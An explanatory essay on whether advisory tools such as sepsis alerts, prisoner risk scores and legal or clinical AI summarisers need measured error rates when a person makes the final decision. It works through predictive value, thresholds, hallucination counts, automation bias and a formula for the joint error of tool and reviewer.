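# Do advisory decision-support tools need measured error rates when a human makes the final decision?

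## Advisory tools and what an error rate measures

An advisory tool gives its output to a person, such as a judge, doctor or official, who makes the final decision and has the formal authority to accept, change or reject that output. Courts, hospitals and government agencies use many such tools, from statistical formulas with a few dozen inputs to large language models, the AI systems that write text. A measured error rate is a count of how often a tool is wrong on cases whose right answer comes from an independent source, with the conditions of the count stated. Some courts, regulators and vendors treat the person's review as a reason not to ask for one. Whether this reasoning is justified depends partly on what is counted, because "error rate" can refer to several quantities, which can differ several-fold for the same tool.

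Whether a tool is advisory depends on how its output is used, not on its technology. If a statute required the detention of everyone above a certain risk score, the same software would no longer be advisory.

Advisory tools produce scores, flags, rankings and drafts. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a scoring tool, PATTERN, to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the electronic health records company Epic Systems supplies to hospitals, flags possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's second version, which recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and issues an alert when the score passes a level the hospital has chosen. A ranking puts cases in order of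 urgency, as a triage list does. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes-screening system of the same name that sorts people into tiers of risk. Every report from the system must carry the words "for clinical reference only", and physicians can accept or override the results of its internal checks. A draft is text for a person to edit and sign, such as a summary of an emergency visit.

### Counting the errors of a flag

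Suppose a hospital runs a flagging tool on 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the illness the tool is meant to detect. This share is called the base rate. The tool has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients with the illness, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of patients without the illness unflagged. It therefore flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and misses 40. Of the 9,800 patients without the illness, it correctly leaves 8,820 unflagged and wrongly flags 980.

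| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A doctor who receives a flag wants to know how likely this patient is to be ill. Neither percentage gives that probability. It is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 160 out of 1,140, or about 14%, so roughly six flags in seven are false. People tend to find this surprising, since 80% and 90% both look respectable. It happens because the healthy group is so large that 10% of 9,800 produces 980 false flags, while 80% of 200 produces 160 true ones.

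The tool's overall error, the share of all cases it gets wrong, is 40 missed illnesses plus 980 false alarms out of 10,000, or 10.2%. A tool that never flags anybody is wrong only about the 200 ill patients, an overall error of 2%. By this measure, the tool that finds 160 sick people has about five times the error of the tool that finds none. Overall error counts a missed illness and a needless second look as equal mistakes, and when few patients are ill, it depends mostly on how the tool classifies healthy people. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same problem in the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The plasma cells that decide the diagnosis may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells on a slide, so a classifier can reach high accuracy on the other cells while doing badly on the plasma cells.

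Hospital data come close to the invented numbers. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. With the alert level at 25, sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6% and positive predictive value 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Those figures imply an overall error rate of about 13%, against 3.3% for a system that never issued an alert. The negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are free of the condition) was 98.5%, but a clinician who assumed every patient was free of sepsis would have been right 96.7% of the time.

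### What moves the numbers

Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the tool, so it can change even when the software does not. It equals sensitivity × base rate, divided by the sum of sensitivity × base rate and (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). In a ward where 20% of 10,000 patients are ill, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces 1,600 true flags and 800 false ones, a positive predictive value of 67%.

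In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the second Epic model through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, setting the cut-off at each to give 60% sensitivity. Specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. But only 20% of the Cleveland alerts were true, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer in Cleveland. It occurred in 1.8% of the encounters the researchers counted there and 6.4% of those in Oregon.

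The cut-off in that study is the decision threshold, the score above which a tool raises a flag. Lowering it catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms, so a tool's sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. To reach 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, although each health system had already tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold would not know how sensitive the tool was for its own patients.

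Developers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without the condition. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. For version 1.3 of PATTERN, the US Department of Justice reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 in its *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). AUC measures how well the tool ranks people, but an official deciding a single case would need to know how many of the prisoners it places in a high-risk class go on to reoffend. In the Boston sepsis data, the AUC was 0.86, yet there were six false alerts for each true one.

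A tool's measured error rate also depends on the unit of counting. Tuttle and colleagues first evaluated the tool using the highest score from each hospitalisation, as most clinical studies do. They then checked each hourly score to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts per true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Both counts are valid, but the hourly one is closer to what a nurse who gets the alerts experiences. The researchers argue that the per-hospitalisation count overstates the tool's performance, partly because it ignores false alarms that come too early in patients who later develop sepsis.

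Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Gitau explains that a well-calibrated model should be correct in about 70% of the cases to which it gives 70% confidence. Good calibration alone does not make a tool useful, since one that assigned a 2% risk to each of the 10,000 patients above would be perfectly calibrated and would help nobody. Poor calibration can mislead a reader who takes the number at face value. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage, but Tuttle and colleagues point out that it is not an absolute probability. Of the Boston hospitalisations that triggered an alert at a score of 25 or above, about one in seven involved sepsis.

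### Errors in written drafts

A flag is either right or wrong, but a page of text can contain several errors of different kinds, so anyone who counts errors in drafts must first decide what to count. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, used three categories. An inaccuracy contradicts the doctor's original note, a hallucination adds something that the note does not contain, and an omission leaves out something relevant. Emergency physicians in training checked summaries that GPT-4, a model from 2023, had written for 100 visits. They found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42%, omissions in 47% and no errors in 33%.

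Those percentages depend on how the researchers set up the test. Of the 48 hallucinations they sorted by type, 15 filled gaps left by removing identifying details from the notes, which a live medical record would not have. The share of summaries with at least one error is also a strict measure, since a single trivial error is enough to count a summary as flawed. The physician who rated potential harm gave the errors an average of 0.57 on a scale of 0 to 7. A few were serious, including one in a summary that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

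Omissions deserve as much attention as invented facts, and they are harder for a reader to catch because nothing on the page looks odd. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries inside a working record system. Their comments were mostly favourable, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts.

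A tool's measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led test of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) count a response as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or is "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not support the claim. One tool, asked about the opinions of a judge who never existed, answered with a real case by someone else. A link checker would have passed that citation. Raters in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* marked some inferences as hallucinations even though they did not consider them inaccurate, such as a diagnosis that the caller had implied but not stated.

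### The tool, the person and the two together

All the figures so far describe tool-alone error, the tool's error rate before anyone reviews its output. When a person makes the final decision, two other rates also matter. Unaided error is the person's error rate on the same cases without the tool, and joint error is the error rate of the final decisions people make with it. Joint error can be higher or lower than either of the others, depending on how well the person tells good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people taking advice from an AI system, therefore treats human accuracy, AI accuracy and combined accuracy separately.

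Studies often measure only two of three things: how the tool performs alone, how people perform without it, and how people perform with it. For its *VLAIR* report, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 US legal research questions to four products and to practising lawyers, with responses from July 2025. The products scored 74 to 78% on a weighted scale of accuracy, sourcing and presentation, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers worked without generative AI and the products worked without lawyers, so the report doesn't measure how lawyers perform when using one of the products, which is how a law firm would work. By contrast, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares clinicians working alone with clinicians who have AI advice. It counts needless treatments and missed treatments separately, since advice may reduce one and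 increase the other.

A tool's own error rate is hard to isolate once the tool is in use. The Boston hospitals ran the sepsis model silently, so clinicians never saw the scores and the count gives a fairly clean error rate for the tool alone. Wong and colleagues studied hospitals where the alerts were live. They counted a case as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. They acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's apparent accuracy, though sepsis rates at the four systems did not change after the new version was introduced.

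### Measured, claimed and unknown rates

An error rate is measured if someone has counted the tool's errors against independent answers and published the test conditions. It is a claim if the seller states a figure without giving the count behind it. It is unknown if nobody has counted, or if whoever counted has kept the result private.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The claim is less precise than it looks, because the quoted phrase doesn't specify whether the rate is per 100,000 summaries, sentences or patients, and the rate depends on what the company regarded as severe. The Texas Attorney General concluded in September 2024 that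 the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

There was a similar gap in law. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive spoke of reducing hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested the two companies' tools on 202 preregistered queries and found hallucinations in 17 to 33% of responses, depending on the product. LexisNexis replied, in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that its own analysis "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination". Part of the disagreement is over the definition of hallucination, since under a narrow definition a citation that links to a real but irrelevant case counts as a success. Outsiders cannot settle another part of it while LexisNexis's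 analysis is unpublished.

Vendors' accuracy claims are sometimes right. Epic told Wong and colleagues in a video call that its own validation had found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the independent study found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The independent study also reported what the AUC leaves out, most importantly the low positive predictive value and the variation between hospitals.

Measured rates also become outdated. The Stanford test used 2024 versions of the legal products, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading it with caution for that reason. The Vals figures don't update it because they include neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. A law firm choosing a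 product can't see that vendor's rate, though the vendor presumably knows it.

Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly switch on sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. The local error rate is then unknown, regardless of what published studies report. An error rate can also be measured for a whole population but unknown for the groups within it. DIASENTINEL's developers report good calibration for each risk tier, but leave for future work whether the system's error rates are the same for women and men.

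## The argument that human review makes measurement unnecessary

Organisations that have not counted a tool's errors often point to the person who reviews its output. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city that uses software called Avola to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. In its public register of algorithms, the city insists that Avola decides nothing by itself and that the caseworker has the final say. Asked about error metrics in the city's impact assessment, staff answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations, and they acknowledge that the vendor may test Avola thoroughly. But the city had no figure for how often the software is wrong.

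*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes American examples of this argument. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool to score the risk to children named in calls to its child welfare service. The county expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers would use their own discretion. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS score for a defendant's risk of being arrested again, acknowledged that COMPAS makes mistakes and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate.

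Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The tool only informs. A person makes the decision.
2. The person can tell when the tool is wrong.
3. The person will in fact check the output, and will override it when it is wrong.
4. The person is accountable for the decision, and this deters careless use.
5. So the tool's mistakes do not reach the outcome, and nobody needs to count them.

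Whether reviewers can spot mistakes, and whether they act on them, are empirical questions that anyone could test by putting known errors into a tool's output and seeing what reviewers do. The law determines who is accountable, but whether accountability works as a deterrent is also an empirical question. The claim that the tool only informs is true by definition if it means that a human has the authority to decide, but the claim that the tool doesn't influence the decision is empirical and may be false. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that a system can shift a reviewer's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility while the reviewer stays formally in charge.

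Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. False sepsis alerts can take up a lot of staff time even if a nurse correctly dismisses every one and no error reaches a patient. Reviewers also need some idea of how often the tool fails, and on what, to decide how much checking to do.

### The strongest version of the argument

A defender of the argument can accept that reviewers make mistakes and still point out that professionals often take advice from sources with no published error rate. A doctor consults a textbook or a colleague, and a judge reads a clerk's memo. We hold the doctor and the judge responsible for what they do with the advice, and that seems to work tolerably well. Friedman (2024), in *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software*, writes that clinical decision support is as old as medical documents, and cites a 2014 US government report that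 lists computerised alerts alongside clinical guidelines. The defender can ask why an alert needs an error rate if a guideline does not.

Measurement also costs money, and a small clinic or legal aid office that had to pay for it might go without a useful tool. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York court system's rules on AI, agrees that legal aid clinics and trial judges should not be measuring AI reliability. He argues that computing researchers and lawyers should build shared evidence instead.

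The strongest point in this argument's favor is probably that unaided human judgment is seldom measured either. Few judges or caseworkers know their own error rate. Requiring an error rate only for the software looks like a double standard, and it could leave decisions to people who do worse without it, simply because nobody has counted their mistakes.

The analogies are weaker than they look, because each of these advisers has safeguards that partly substitute for an error rate. Thousands of people read the same textbook, and some of them report its mistakes. A textbook also makes general statements and leaves the doctor to apply them, whereas a risk score is already about a particular patient. A colleague can explain their reasons, admit to being unsure and build a reputation. A clerk's memo cites cases that the judge can read. A tool's blind spot also affects every court that uses it,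 rather than just the one judge a clerk works for.

The point about unaided judgment is fair, but it is a reason to measure people too. It also weakens the case for relying on review, because nobody knows how good the reviewers are. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a tool's accuracy generally can't be worked out from one human verdict per output if the human's reliability is unknown. Suppose caseworkers reject 5% of a tool's recommendations and never reject a correct one. That rejection rate is consistent with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time if they catch every mistake, 10% if they catch half, and 20% if they catch a quarter.

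### Hard cases

Some of the argument's premises can be true when others are false. Five cases, some of them invented, show how much the truth of each premise depends on the kind of advice and the conditions of review.

| Case | Tool only informs | Person can spot errors | Person checks and overrides | Accountability deters carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator with a checkable answer | Holds | Holds | Holds, since checking is cheap | Holds |
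| Colleague with a track record | Holds | Holds in part | Holds when something looks odd | Holds for both people |
| Alarm that leaves no time for review | Fails in practice | Fails in the time available | Fails | Weak |
| Ranked list whose lower entries nobody opens | Fails for those entries | Fails for those entries | Fails for those entries | Weak |
| Random but fluent adviser | Holds formally | Fails unless the person redoes the work | Depends on the person | Weak |

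The argument is strongest for tools like calculators. Someone who multiplies 49 by 88 and gets 43,120 can tell that the answer is wrong, because 50 times 88 is 4,400. Some errors in legal drafts are also easy to check for. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist. Williams contrasts these errors of commission with errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. To find a missing precedent, the lawyer has to redo the research. So the same tool can make some mistakes that are easy to check for and others that are not.

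A colleague's track record is a rough error rate. A doctor who has worked with a radiologist for ten years knows how often she is wrong and on which scans. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI tools. Williams reports that it allows a lawyer to verify less when earlier testing of a tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", but warns that the experience may not transfer. A lawyer who has found a tool reliable for summarising short documents has learned little about how it handles long ones, and vendors can change a model without changing its name.

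When an alarm leaves no time for review, a person's formal authority to override it is useless. A driver who has half a second to respond to a collision warning either brakes or doesn't, so the system's false alarms and misses affect the outcome almost directly. Ordinary workloads can have a similar but milder effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of human control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. In the Dutch study, a civil society worker pointed out that the register contains no information about such conditions. Caseworkers might be short of time, and quality assurance staff check whether caseworkers can justify departing from Avola's recommendation.

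Suppose lawyers have software rank 100,000 documents by relevance and then read the top 5,000. By reading carefully, they can find the irrelevant documents among those 5,000, but they can't find the relevant ones among the 95,000 they don't read. The software's ranking is the final decision on those. The lawyers can easily estimate how many they missed by reading a random sample of the unread documents. If 10 documents in a sample of 1,000 turn out to be relevant, they have probably missed about 950 relevant documents.

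Lawyers already do something close to this in technology-assisted review, where software finds the relevant documents in a lawsuit. Williams calls it the one narrow area of legal AI with a robust body of evidence and notes that courts have accepted it on that basis for over a decade. Measurement is easier there because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate.

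The argument has the most trouble with software that recommends detention or release at random, with equal odds, and then writes a persuasive paragraph in support. The software has no formal power, and a qualified judge reviews its output and is accountable for the decision. All of this is also true of a good tool, so if these facts made measurement unnecessary for the good tool, they would make it unnecessary for the random one too. A judge who reads one recommendation at a time may never notice the problem, since about half of the recommendations will be right and all of them will sound sensible. A tally of right and wrong recommendations would reveal it fairly quickly.

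The software's errors would do no harm if the judge worked out every case independently, but then the software would have no effect on decisions. Green makes the same objection to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in the *Loomis* sentencing case, which allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. There is no reason to use a score unless it changes some decisions, and if it does, its accuracy matters.

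### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green, at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people can't do the job these policies give them, citing research in which people follow bad advice, override good advice, and get little help from explanations or training. He says oversight therefore makes weak tools look safe, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to improve or drop.

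Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of its algorithm for assessing job seekers when promoting it, but called it a "second opinion" when critics objected. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although Green notes that the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%. The people who were blamed had little say in choosing the system. Accountability may therefore do nothing to make buyers choose systems more carefully, even if it makes reviewers more careful.

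Accountability does not reliably make reviewers careful either. Lawyers who file invented citations risk sanctions, yet Williams cites a database that had logged more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal matters. That count has no denominator, so we can't tell from it how many lawyers the threat of sanctions has made more careful.

The best reply to Green is that he compares oversight with an ideal, when a reviewer who catches a third of a tool's mistakes is better than no reviewer. Green would often fall back on people deciding alone, though he acknowledges evidence that algorithms predict more accurately than public servants. His article also includes evidence against his view, from a study which found that staff overrode many of the Allegheny County tool's errors.

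Better procedures might help too. Green thinks it is promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's advice, and he calls the upper limit of oversight "an open empirical question". *Beyond AI advice* goes further by having the person and the AI judge each case independently before a person approves the final choice.

I think this reply refutes the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it doesn't justify skipping measurement. Nobody can know that reviewers catch a third of the mistakes without counting them. Green himself proposes that agencies show, before they adopt a tool, that it is accurate and that people can oversee it. He found no policy that required testing people and the tool together before use.

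### The control problem

Green's concern is that people review tools badly. Zerilli and co-authors argue in a 2019 paper that people may be at their worst when reviewing good tools. They call this the control problem, the tendency of a person supervising a reliable system to become complacent, rely on it too much or defer to it too readily. They trace it to four causes. The system may handle more information, or work faster, than the person can follow. People cannot keep watching for rare faults for long. After a long run of correct outputs, they come to expect another. Their skills also fade when they stop using them.

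If this is right, the danger doesn't fall steadily as tools improve. People stay suspicious of a tool that is wrong one time in three, but they may accept every output of a tool that is wrong one time in 200, including the errors. (These numbers are illustrative.) Zerilli and co-authors think the danger practically disappears only when a tool is close to perfect. With some exceptions, they therefore advise against using algorithmic tools in high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people.

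One exception is for tools that are plainly imperfect but draw on information the person lacks. Another approach is to redesign the task. For example, New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned to let software approve simple claims but never decline one. Staff would handle every claim the software did not approve. A mistaken approval would cost the agency money, but no injured person could lose a claim because of the software alone.

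The best reply is that much of this evidence comes from aircraft, ships, cars and industrial plants, where people monitor a system for hours. A judge's task, reading a file and giving reasons for a decision, is quite different. Green reports that American judges regularly depart from the advice of risk tools, which is the opposite of complacency, although he thinks their departures usually make things worse. Zerilli and co-authors also cite an experiment in which holding participants accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice. This gives some support to the premise about accountability, though they also cite other researchers' warning that the result is not conclusive.

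It is hard to say how far the control problem applies to a particular court or clinic. But the reviewer's vigilance is not a reason to skip measuring the tool, because how vigilant the reviewer is likely to be depends partly on how reliable the tool is. The court or clinic needs the tool's error rate to judge whether it is in the range where people stop checking.

### No measurement, less measurement, or measuring the pair

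People who point to the human reviewer may be drawing any of three conclusions, and the argument supports them to very different degrees.

Human review would make measurement unnecessary only if reviewers caught nearly every mistake, including what the tool left out, with almost no effort. Of the five cases above, only the calculator comes close to meeting that condition.

A more modest conclusion, and often a correct one, is that a reviewed tool needs less measurement than one that acts alone. If a tool suggests headings for an internal memo, the writer can see at a glance whether they fit, and a formal study would waste money. How much testing is reasonable should depend on the stakes, the effort of checking and the existing evidence. US law takes a related approach to some medical software. One of its criteria, quoted in Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big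 Shift* (2023), is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. But a reviewed tool still needs some measurement, and how much depends on whether people actually catch its errors.

The remaining conclusion is that testers should measure the person and the tool together, because the final decisions are what matter. This takes more work than measuring the tool alone, and it can show that the tool helps. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes software that helps people check whether a court should rule against someone who never answered a lawsuit. People who used it were 6.0% more accurate on average than people without it, and over 25% faster.

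However, adding a person does not always improve on the tool. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared an AI system with people who used it to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The people typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual events, but those who used a transparent version of the AI as a quality check often did better than the AI alone on the overall counts that matter to clinicians.

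Testers still need the tool's own error rate even if they test the tool and its user together. If the pair does badly, they need the error rates of the tool alone and of people working without it to tell whether the software gave poor advice or people misused good advice. The joint result also applies only to the people and working conditions in the test, so a hospital that cuts review time can't assume that it still holds. When the vendor releases a new version, testers can quickly run it on the same cases with known answers, whereas repeating the joint test takes staff away from their work again.

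## How a tool's errors reach the final decision

Suppose a tool advises on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis or a claimant qualifies for a benefit. How often the person's final decision is wrong depends on three numbers: e, the tool's own error rate; a, the chance that the final decision is wrong when the tool's advice is wrong; and b, the chance that the final decision is wrong when the advice is right.

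A final decision can go wrong in two ways. Either the tool was wrong and the person did not correct it, which happens in a share e × a of all cases, or the tool was right and the person still reached the wrong answer, which happens in a share (1 − e) × b. No case belongs to both groups, so the joint error E is their sum:

E = e·a + (1 − e)·b

This is arithmetic and involves no theory of how people think. Because *a* includes cases that people would have got wrong anyway, it is not the rate at which the tool misleads them. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed a study in which radiologists read knee scans, saw the advice of a simulated AI system and then gave a final answer. The final answer was wrong 103 times after wrong advice, but in 82 of those cases the radiologist had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

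### The same reviewers with two different tools

In this example, which uses invented numbers, reviewers fail to catch half of a tool's mistakes (a = 50%) and get 3% of cases wrong when its advice is right (b = 3%). Without the tool, they get 12% of cases wrong. The table shows their results over 10,000 cases, first with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time and then with one that is wrong 25% of the time.

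| | Tool wrong in 10% of cases | Tool wrong in 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with wrong advice | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Wrong final decisions among them (50%) | 500 | 1,250 |
| Cases with right advice | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| Wrong final decisions among them (3%) | 270 | 225 |
| All wrong final decisions | 770 | 1,475 |
| Wrong decisions without the tool | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The joint error is 7.7% with the better tool, more than a third below the reviewers' error rate without a tool, and about 14.8% with the worse tool, nearly a quarter above it. The reviewers are equally skilled, careful and accountable in both cases. A manager therefore can't tell from their diligence alone whether the tool is helping, because that depends on its error rate, e.

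The break-even point is the value of e at which the joint error equals the unaided error. Calling the unaided error h, it is

e = (h − b) / (a − b) = (12 − 3) / (50 − 3) ≈ 19%

If all cases are equally hard for people working alone, right advice lowers their chance of error by 9 points, from 12% to 3%, and wrong advice raises it by 38 points, from 12% to 50%. The tool therefore has to be right a little over four times for every time it is wrong, or reviewers will make more errors with it than without it.

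No single break-even point holds for all tools. With the same a and b, it would be 36% for novices who get 20% of cases wrong alone and 4% for experts who get 5% wrong, so a tool that is wrong 10% of the time could help the novices and harm the experts. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites Wickens and Dixon's finding that an automated aid may be worse than none once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. That is an e of 25 to 30%, somewhat higher than in the invented example, and it too comes from particular tasks and people.

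Reviewers may not be able to work out e from their own experience. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback were less easily persuaded by an assistant's false claims than others were by true ones, yet they came to trust the unreliable assistant as much as the others trusted the reliable one. The paper suggests that people need outside confirmation before their doubts about single answers become doubts about the system. The experiments used fact questions put to chat assistants. A caseworker who sees the same kind of file every day might learn faster, but few caseworkers find out which of their decisions were wrong.

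### When the tool's error rate does not matter

The formula can also be written as E = b + e × (a − b), so each additional point of tool error raises the joint error by a − b points. For the reviewers above, that is 0.47 points. If a equals b, e drops out of the formula, and only then can the joint error be known without the tool's error rate.

The condition a = b means that the final decision is equally likely to be wrong whether the advice was right or wrong. A perfect reviewer would meet it, with a and b both zero, but wouldn't need advice on a yes-or-no question, because knowing whether the advice is right is the same as knowing the answer. A reviewer who ignores the tool would also meet it, with a and b both at the unaided error rate of 12%, as long as the cases the tool gets wrong are no harder or easier for people than the rest.

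A tool could also meet this condition if its mere presence made people more careful on every case, as a checklist does, and so reduced a and b equally. A tool that helps only in this way could be worth having even if its advice were random, but a checklist would be cheaper.

In practice, a reviewer could come close to meeting the condition by recording an answer before seeing the tool's output and never changing it in response. But then the tool would change no decisions, as with the judge who works out every case independently, and it would save no time.

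*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment reviews in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and illustrates how much the tool can matter when the reviewers stay the same. In the simulation, software flags possible errors and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among them. If staff rely on the flags alone, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors when the software flags 60% of the detectable errors, and 21 do when it flags all of them. Keeping the software's rate at 80% and changing the reviewers' success rate to 60% or 100% gives the same two totals, because the share of detectable errors that gets fixed is the product of the two rates. The rates are assumptions, so the simulation doesn't measure how good an agency's software or staff are.

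### Two tools with the same error rate

A tool's error rate alone does not determine how often the final decision is wrong, because reviewers catch some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Suppose two tools are each wrong in 15% of cases, and with either one, reviewers decide wrongly in 3% of the cases where the tool is right. The first tool makes glaring mistakes, such as recommending a children's dose for an adult, and reviewers miss 20% of them. The second makes plausible mistakes, and reviewers miss 80%. The final decision is then wrong in about 5.6% of cases with the first tool and 14.6% with the second. If reviewers working without a tool are wrong in 12% of cases, the first tool more than halves their error rate and the second raises it. Cutting the second tool's own error rate to 8% would still leave 9.2% of final decisions wrong, well above the rate with the first tool, even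 though the first tool would be wrong more often.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) found in experiments that the most accurate model did not always lead to the best joint performance by the human and the tool. It argues that developers should train a tool to maximise the team's results rather than accuracy alone.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports that people learn more easily when to distrust a tool if its mistakes fit a simple rule. Mistakes are hard to catch when the tool fails on the same cases as the person. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* centres on this problem in an early model of people reading X-ray films for cancer with the help of software. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi tried to estimate the failure probability of reader and software working together from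 how much their failures overlap. This overlap can differ greatly between two tools with equal error rates, and between two readers using the same tool.

In real cases, tools with equal error rates have led to different error rates in the final decisions, although none of these cases is a clean comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people used an AI system to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds. The system was right 73% of the time on both tasks, and the participants came from the same pool. With its help, people got 31% of the hotel reviews and 10% of the birds wrong, compared with 45% and 19% on their own. Vaccaro and her co-authors think that people who are poor at a task are also poor at judging when to trust the tool.

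Two of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed used simulated systems that were right about 80% of the time. Radiologists reading knee scans ended up wrong in 23% of cases, and clinicians rating ulcerative colitis in 16%. The colitis clinicians caught slightly fewer of the system's mistakes, but the radiologists had more errors overall because they were wrong about twice as often after correct advice. When a tool is usually right, most cases involve correct advice, so rejecting good advice can cause as many errors as accepting bad advice.

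### Measuring the joint error directly

The strongest reply to the argument for measuring the tool is that its own error rate, e, can mislead on its own, so a hospital should measure the error rate of the final decisions, E, instead. If doctors are wrong 12% of the time alone and 7.7% of the time with the tool, the hospital can conclude that the tool is worth having without knowing e, a or b. This reply is correct, and it is a reason to reject any rule that accepts a vendor's tool-alone figure as proof that a tool is useful.

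It does not support leaving the tool's error rate, e, unmeasured, though, because measuring the final error rate, E, also produces the data for e, a and b. To find E, testers need cases with known answers, the tool's advice on each and the final decisions. Comparing the advice with the answers gives e, and sorting the final decisions by whether the advice was right gives a and b.

Few studies have measured the error rate of final decisions that people make with a tool's help. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled 29 sets of results for AI alone but found only three studies of clinicians reading scans with AI help. The results of such studies can also change with the version of the tool, the population or the workload.

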